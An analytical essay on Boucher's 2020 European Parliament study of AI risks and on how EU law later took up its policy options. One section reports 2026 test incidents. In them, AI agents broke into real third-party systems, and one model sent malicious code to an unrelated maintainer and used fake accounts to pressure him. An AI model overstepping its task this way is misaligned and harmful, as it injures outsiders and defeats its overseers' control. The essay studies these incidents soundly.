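A system can be aligned with the intentions of its developer or user but not with public values, or the reverse. A face scanner that does what the police want may still violate the public's idea of privacy. An AI agent that leaked its developer's files to expose a crime might be acting on widely shared values, but it would be disobeying its developer. Boucher classes the risk of machines failing to do what their makers intended as speculative.

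### Keeping future risks apart from present harms

Boucher wants separate debates about present and speculative AI because each can distract from the other. Dismissing superintelligence as unrealistic may be correct, but it doesn't help a prisoner whose parole depends on a biased algorithm. Dramatic visions also attract too much attention and distort expectations. He is as sceptical of the frightening visions as of the optimistic ones, in which AI makes everyone healthy and frees them from work.

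Boucher gives two reasons for discussing extreme scenarios anyway. Some outcomes are so serious that even a very small chance of them demands "at least some reflection and preparation". The scenarios also exaggerate present trends, which can help people work out what they want from technology. In the briefing, he adds that the scenarios only seem so extreme because realistic ones are too dull for films and headlines.

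A small chance of catastrophe may justify much more than some reflection. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. How much preparation makes sense therefore depends on the probability, which the label "speculative" doesn't specify.

Two of the speculative risks, including the one to jobs, extend present ones. Pessimists imagine that AI's owners grow rich while displaced workers lose their incomes and bargaining power, whereas optimists imagine that machines do the work and everyone lives off the proceeds. Boucher notes that both could happen at once in different countries. In the briefing he rejected the popular forecast that better jobs would replace the lost ones, because it lacked a serious empirical basis. The study leaves out this criticism and says only that the effects will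 probably vary with workers' skills, sector, location and ability to retrain.

The risk that people lose their autonomy extends the problem of automation bias. The present danger is that people rely on machines that are worse than they think. In the future, people may correctly recognise that a machine makes better decisions and leave everything to it. Boucher wrote in the briefing that human and machine autonomy need not be a zero-sum game, because AI could help people to decide for themselves. He was more pessimistic in the study, where he wrote that they "might be seen as" a zero-sum game. Over-reliance on today's tools could grow into this future problem, so a committee would need to study both.

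Boucher calls artificial consciousness perhaps the most distant prospect of all, and says it would raise questions about whether machines can suffer or deserve rights. Unlike the other speculative risks, it doesn't grow out of any of the present harms. He writes that today's AI "clearly lacks" emotions, consciousness and free will, but in the next paragraph he says that accounts of what these are, and of how we can be sure that others have them, remain incomplete. That makes "clearly" hard to justify, even if he was right about the systems of 2020. The earlier briefing was more dramatic, and named artificial consciousness, with its potentially infinite suffering, as a possible red line alongside fully autonomous weapons. The study moves the weapons to the present challenges.

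### Runaway AI and the incidents of 2026

Boucher describes two versions of runaway AI. In one, a system develops its own aims and hides them until it is too powerful to stop. In the other, it pursues a carelessly worded goal that people gave it, such as "create paperclips", until it has enslaved humanity or turned all matter on Earth into paperclips. He then writes: "Today's AI presents no such risks". In the earlier briefing, he had described an "immense gap" between the paperclip machine and the state of the art. That wording holds up better because a gap can close. The later statement was reasonable for the AI of June 2020, but evidence from 2026 makes it hard to say the same of current systems.

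In July 2026, UK AISI was testing whether AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

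MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also took unsanctioned actions. It summarises a statement in which the institute called this "a shift in the risk landscape", because harm can now come from agents that exceed their instructions as well as from people who misuse them.

This looks like a very small version of the paperclip story, with an agent pursuing a legitimate goal at the expense of outsiders. It was nowhere near a threat to humanity, and the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers. The model may also have believed that the outsiders were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its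 justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

These recreations used simulated targets, so they are indirect evidence of how a model treats real people. But the original maintainer was a real person, who did not benefit from the model's belief that its targets were imaginary.

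In four other cases, Claude models broke into real third-party systems during tests. The people who set up the tests bear more of the blame here. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. That is somewhat reassuring, although only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look.

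Anthropic still considers the danger from its models low. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably limit any catastrophe. It also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good test results less informative. Some outside evidence supports the low rating. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether four advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 but not Mythos 5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed case.

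Outsiders have limited means of checking Anthropic's argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a public that can learn about a company's risks only with the company's permission still faces the deliberate kind of opacity that Boucher described.

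In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low" because of the recent incidents. Not every catastrophe threatens humanity's existence, so people who rate current models as low-risk can reasonably say the existential risk is lower still. But even Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in reassuring the public, doesn't claim that its models pose no risk of catastrophe.

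Boucher was mainly worried about machines that are less intelligent than people think. The July incident does not fit well under overuse for that reason, even though people gave the agents internet access and removed some of their safeguards. Mythos 5 was dangerous because it was capable enough to plan an attack, whether or not it counts as AGI.

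## The policy options, and which of them became law

In chapter 4 of the 2020 study, Boucher lists 114 bullet-pointed options for what governments, companies and others could do about AI. They fall into three groups of seven themes each, with 45 options on regulation and the economy, 28 on technology, and 41 on society and ethics. He presents them as possibilities that readers can adapt to particular kinds of AI, not as recommendations.

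The list has fewer than 114 separate ideas, since a few, including moratoriums, appear twice. It also focuses less on restrictions than one might expect after a chapter on risks. Its longest theme, with 12 options, is support for European AI, for instance through investment, better networks and help for small firms.

Boucher asks three broader questions before listing the options. The first is whether there should be rules specifically for AI, or whether legislators should update technology-neutral rules that apply to everyone. The second is whether new or existing institutions should deal with AI. The third is who should regulate it: national governments, the EU, international bodies such as the OECD and the UN, or the industry itself. He says that every approach has advantages and disadvantages, but doesn't set them out. He is firmer about the common advice to leave technology alone for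 the sake of innovation, arguing that doing nothing is also a policy and that governments should choose it only deliberately.

The EU responded mainly with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets rules specifically for AI in every member state. Technology-neutral laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still apply alongside it. The Act includes several of Boucher's options, but this doesn't show that he influenced it. He took many of them from other people, and the Commission's February 2020 white paper, which he cites, had already proposed regulating AI according to risk.

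### Rules that depend on the risk

Under a risk-based approach, a developer's duties depend on how much harm its product could do. Boucher argues for this because neither the technique nor the sector is a good guide to risk by itself. For example, a court can use AI to search old judgments with little danger, but using it to predict who will reoffend is much more dangerous. He suggests that high-risk uses could require impact assessments and unacceptable ones could be banned, but he cautions that "high risk" can be defined in many ways.

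The AI Act bans some practices. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or is used for certain purposes in eight areas, including recruitment, education and policing. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage the risks, check their training data and document how the system works. The Act requires only transparency for some other systems and sets no requirements for most.

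Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, which none of Boucher's 114 options deals with specifically. The rules for these models depend on their capabilities rather than their uses, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. By then legislators had postponed the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026),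 the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. That was less than a week before the original start date.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk AI excessive and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". The main duties have indeed changed little, but the delay matters a great deal to anyone a biased program rejects before December 2027.

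For some people it will last longer. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their developers change the design significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could start selling a hiring program to private employers in November 2027 and keep selling the same version without ever having to meet the high-risk rules. This gives developers a reason not to improve old products.

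### Disclosure, human review and audits

Boucher suggests giving people the right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, and whether a product sold as AI depends on hidden human workers. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. The Act doesn't require companies to disclose hidden workers, so regulators would have to rely on general rules against misleading advertising.

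He also wants people to be able to have a human review an algorithm's decision and perhaps reverse it. The GDPR already gave people a right to human intervention when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. The AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and override them. Under the Act, the overseers should be aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not prevent it.

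Boucher bases the case for audits on the car emissions scandal, in which testing the finished product did not reveal the cheating. He concludes that authorities sometimes need access to a system's inner workings. He would let them audit either companies under suspicion or high-risk algorithms in general, and warns that they would need considerable skill and money. The AI Act is closer to the first option. For most high-risk uses in the eight areas, developers check their own compliance before they sell the product. Authorities can ask for the documents and data afterwards, and in some cases for the source code.

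High-risk systems will also have to record their activity automatically, and companies will have to keep these logs for at least six months. Developers must enter most of the systems in an EU database, much of which is public, except for entries on policing and migration. Under the 2026 amendments, a developer who decides that a system in one of the eight areas poses no significant risk must still register it, but in less detail than before. This is a useful safeguard, because otherwise nobody outside the company might learn of the exemption. Boucher's idea of public records of personalised prices has not been adopted. Online shops must say when an algorithm has personalised a price, but they don't have to publish what other customers pay.

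### Places to test AI

Some useful AI, such as the new forms of transport Boucher mentions, is hard to prove safe without trying it in the real world, where the law may not yet allow it. He proposes a "sandbox", a limited area in which companies can experiment for a limited time. He accepts that the experiments carry some risk and wants European countries to share the costs and the lessons.

The AI Act requires each member state to take part in at least one sandbox, and the 2026 amendments gave them an extra year, until August 2027. The amendments also allow the Commission to run one for the whole EU. A company that follows the supervisors' guidance in good faith won't face fines under the Act, but must still compensate anyone it injures. These sandboxes therefore help companies comply with the law more than they suspend it. A separate amendment is closer to Boucher's idea, because it lets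 member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as vehicles.

### Who pays for the damage

Under strict liability, somebody must pay for harm even if nobody can prove that they were at fault. Boucher suggests it for operators of high-risk AI, because a victim may be unable to find out what went wrong inside a complex system. The law could require operators to buy insurance, as it does car owners, and a fund could cover harm when nobody can identify who is responsible. He took these ideas from a Commission expert group, which thought the existing liability rules were broadly adequate. Deciding who the operator is can be difficult, because a company that runs a service may have more control over a robot than the person who uses it.

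Boucher also explains why making the machine liable would solve little. Suppose a delivery robot causes €100,000 of damage and the law holds the robot liable. Somebody has to give the robot money before it can pay. If its owner has given it €20,000, the victim still needs €80,000 and will probably sue the owner. The law would have added a step without deciding who bears the cost. In 2017 the Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status for robots, but the AI Act does not include one.

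In October 2020, the Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, was more modest and still depended on fault. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Courts could have ordered AI companies to hand over evidence and, under some conditions, presumed that the AI caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it did not expect governments to agree.

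The Commission proposed the new Product Liability Directive on the same day, and, as Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* recounts, the EU adopted it in October 2024. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It includes several of Boucher's smaller options. Manufacturers are responsible for defects that arise after the sale from changes under their control, and the destruction of personal data can count as damage. If a manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective.

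But this directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so an applicant who is refused a job or a loan because of biased software can't use it, though a pedestrian injured by a faulty robot can. The applicant must rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination, and won't get the help with proving the case that the withdrawn proposal would have given.

### A new agency and an "IPCC for AI"

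By 2020 the Parliament had twice called for an EU agency to deal with AI or algorithms, and the Commission had replied that it saw no need for one. Boucher doesn't take sides, but says an agency would become more attractive if the EU adopted audits, public records and a legal category of high-risk AI. He adds that an agency could not replace specialists in fields such as industrial policy and fundamental rights.

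The EU adopted versions of all three, and it now has an AI Office, though this is part of the Commission and not an independent agency. With some exceptions, the 2026 amendments give the office sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can carry out inspections and impose fines. It is unclear whether the office has enough qualified staff to do this well, and the European Parliament and Council asked the Commission to give it more resources.

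Boucher also mentions an "IPCC for AI", named after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI with 40 members. They serve as individual experts and produce an annual report that summarises the evidence without prescribing policies. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, which slows the work but makes it harder for governments to dismiss the findings later, an advantage the AI panel lacks.

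### Moratoriums and the pace of development

A moratorium can give people time to study a technology, while a permanent ban aims to prevent its use altogether. Boucher discusses both for facial recognition in public places and for autonomous weapons. He has more reservations about these measures than about almost any other option. Development may continue in secret or move to countries that don't enforce the ban, and bans may achieve little once many people have the technology, as with deepfakes.

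Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It has also banned police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, except in certain serious cases such as the search for a missing person. The Act doesn't apply to military AI, so it doesn't restrict autonomous weapons.

A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 will test Boucher's doubt about deepfakes. It covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Because many image generators could produce such material, a developer breaks the law only if the system is intended for that purpose, or if it foreseeably produces the material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law by setting out to make it. The ban won't remove programs that people have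 already downloaded, but it lets authorities act against the companies that offer them.

Boucher also considers controlling the pace of AI. Governments could slow the use of existing systems while they test them, or slow the development of new capabilities by limiting research to small advances and giving experts and the public time to judge each one. He cites Nick Bostrom's argument that a gradual rise to superintelligence might be easier to manage than a sudden one.

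The EU has no law that limits the pace of development in this way, but the idea has gained support inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This resembles Boucher's pause for evaluation, though Amodei opposes a general pause. If only American companies had to wait, the work could continue elsewhere, which is the weakness Boucher saw in moratoriums.

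### Technical fixes and ethics codes

Boucher is often more sceptical about the technical options. Removing labels such as "man" and "woman" from data may only hide a bias, since other data can still act as proxies for them. He thinks it may be better to point out the bias and limit what people use the system for. European law has moved in the same direction. The 2026 amendments allow far more developers and users of AI to process sensitive data to check for bias, provided that no other data would do and that they delete it afterwards. Without such data, an employer can hardly check whether a program rejects too many applicants from an ethnic minority.

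Kill switches let a person stop a machine at once, and the AI Act will require a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems. Boucher calls them a last resort and warns that people use them only when the trouble is visible, which may be too late. He also mentions "walling off" an advanced AI from the internet, and the worry that a superintelligence could outsmart its guards, which the models in the 2026 tests with the configuration error did not need to do.

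Boucher listed watermarks that identify text or images as AI-generated among the speculative options. The law now requires developers of generative AI to mark its output in a way that software can detect. For systems already on the market in August 2026, developers had until 2 December to comply. Boucher notes that the mark has to suit the format, and text is the hardest case because rewriting a paragraph can remove it. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

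On ethics, Boucher argues that it is easy to agree on principles such as human dignity, but that the agreement may break down once somebody has to say what a principle forbids, especially if the rules are binding and carry penalties. He still regards binding law as an option if the industry can't agree on adequate principles, since nobody can enforce a company's own code against it.

Votes in the Parliament fit this prediction only loosely. Members passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. They passed the 2026 amendments by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release. Europeans had elected a new Parliament between the two votes, and members may have abstained because the changes went too far or not far enough. One amendment did soften a binding rule. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff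 knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures that help them learn.

### The case against an unranked list

Boucher lists 114 options but doesn't tell politicians where to start. He treats universal basic income, which would transform public spending, much the same as asking programmers to add comments to their code. He rarely says what an option would cost, how strong the evidence for it is or whether the EU has the power to adopt it. Some options are alternatives to each other, such as relying on existing bodies or creating new ones, so nobody could adopt the whole list.

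The case for neutrality is that EPRS works for members of every party. Choosing between privacy and better policing, or between cheaper and safer products, is a judgement about values that voters elected the members to make. If researchers recommended one side's policies, the other side would soon stop trusting their explanations of how the technology works.

That is a good reason not to recommend policies, but it doesn't justify leaving out costs and evidence. The climate panel also avoids prescribing policies, but it compares what different measures would cost and achieve. Boucher could have done the same for perhaps twenty options, and members of any party could have used the result. He is most useful where he does something like this, as with legal liability for robots, and there he isn't neutral at all. His choice of which options to include was also a judgement, as the lack of any for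 general-purpose models shows in hindsight.

### Five messages and Europe's own race

The study ends with five messages:

1. Language matters, because the term "AI" gets in the way of useful debate.
2. Algorithms are subjective, and AI should counteract inequality and not reinforce it.
3. AI is not an end in itself, so people should start with problems and ask whether AI can help.
4. AI might fall short of its promises. Developers should promise less and aim for larger benefits.
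5. Europe needs to run its own AI race.

The fifth message is somewhat inconsistent with the first. Under the heading of language, Boucher criticises people who describe AI development as a race, although he uses the metaphor himself a few pages later. He argues that it suggests a single technology with one finish line and one winner, and leaves out the benefits of cooperation. It also makes countries feel they must copy whoever is ahead, which can lead to a race to the bottom.

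Boucher probably means that Europe should choose its own goals. The race he describes has a meaningful role for citizens, a market in which small firms can compete, and safeguards based on European values and law, none of which requires beating anyone. But the word "race" implies competitors, and politicians who remember only the slogan could use it to justify the hurry he warns against.

Since then, Europe has found it hard to ignore its competitors in AI. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the liability proposal, just after the US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Competitiveness was also one of the stated reasons for the 2026 amendments.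 A country can set its own goals for AI and still reasonably worry that its companies will fall behind, and Boucher's fifth message includes no advice on what to do when the two conflict.
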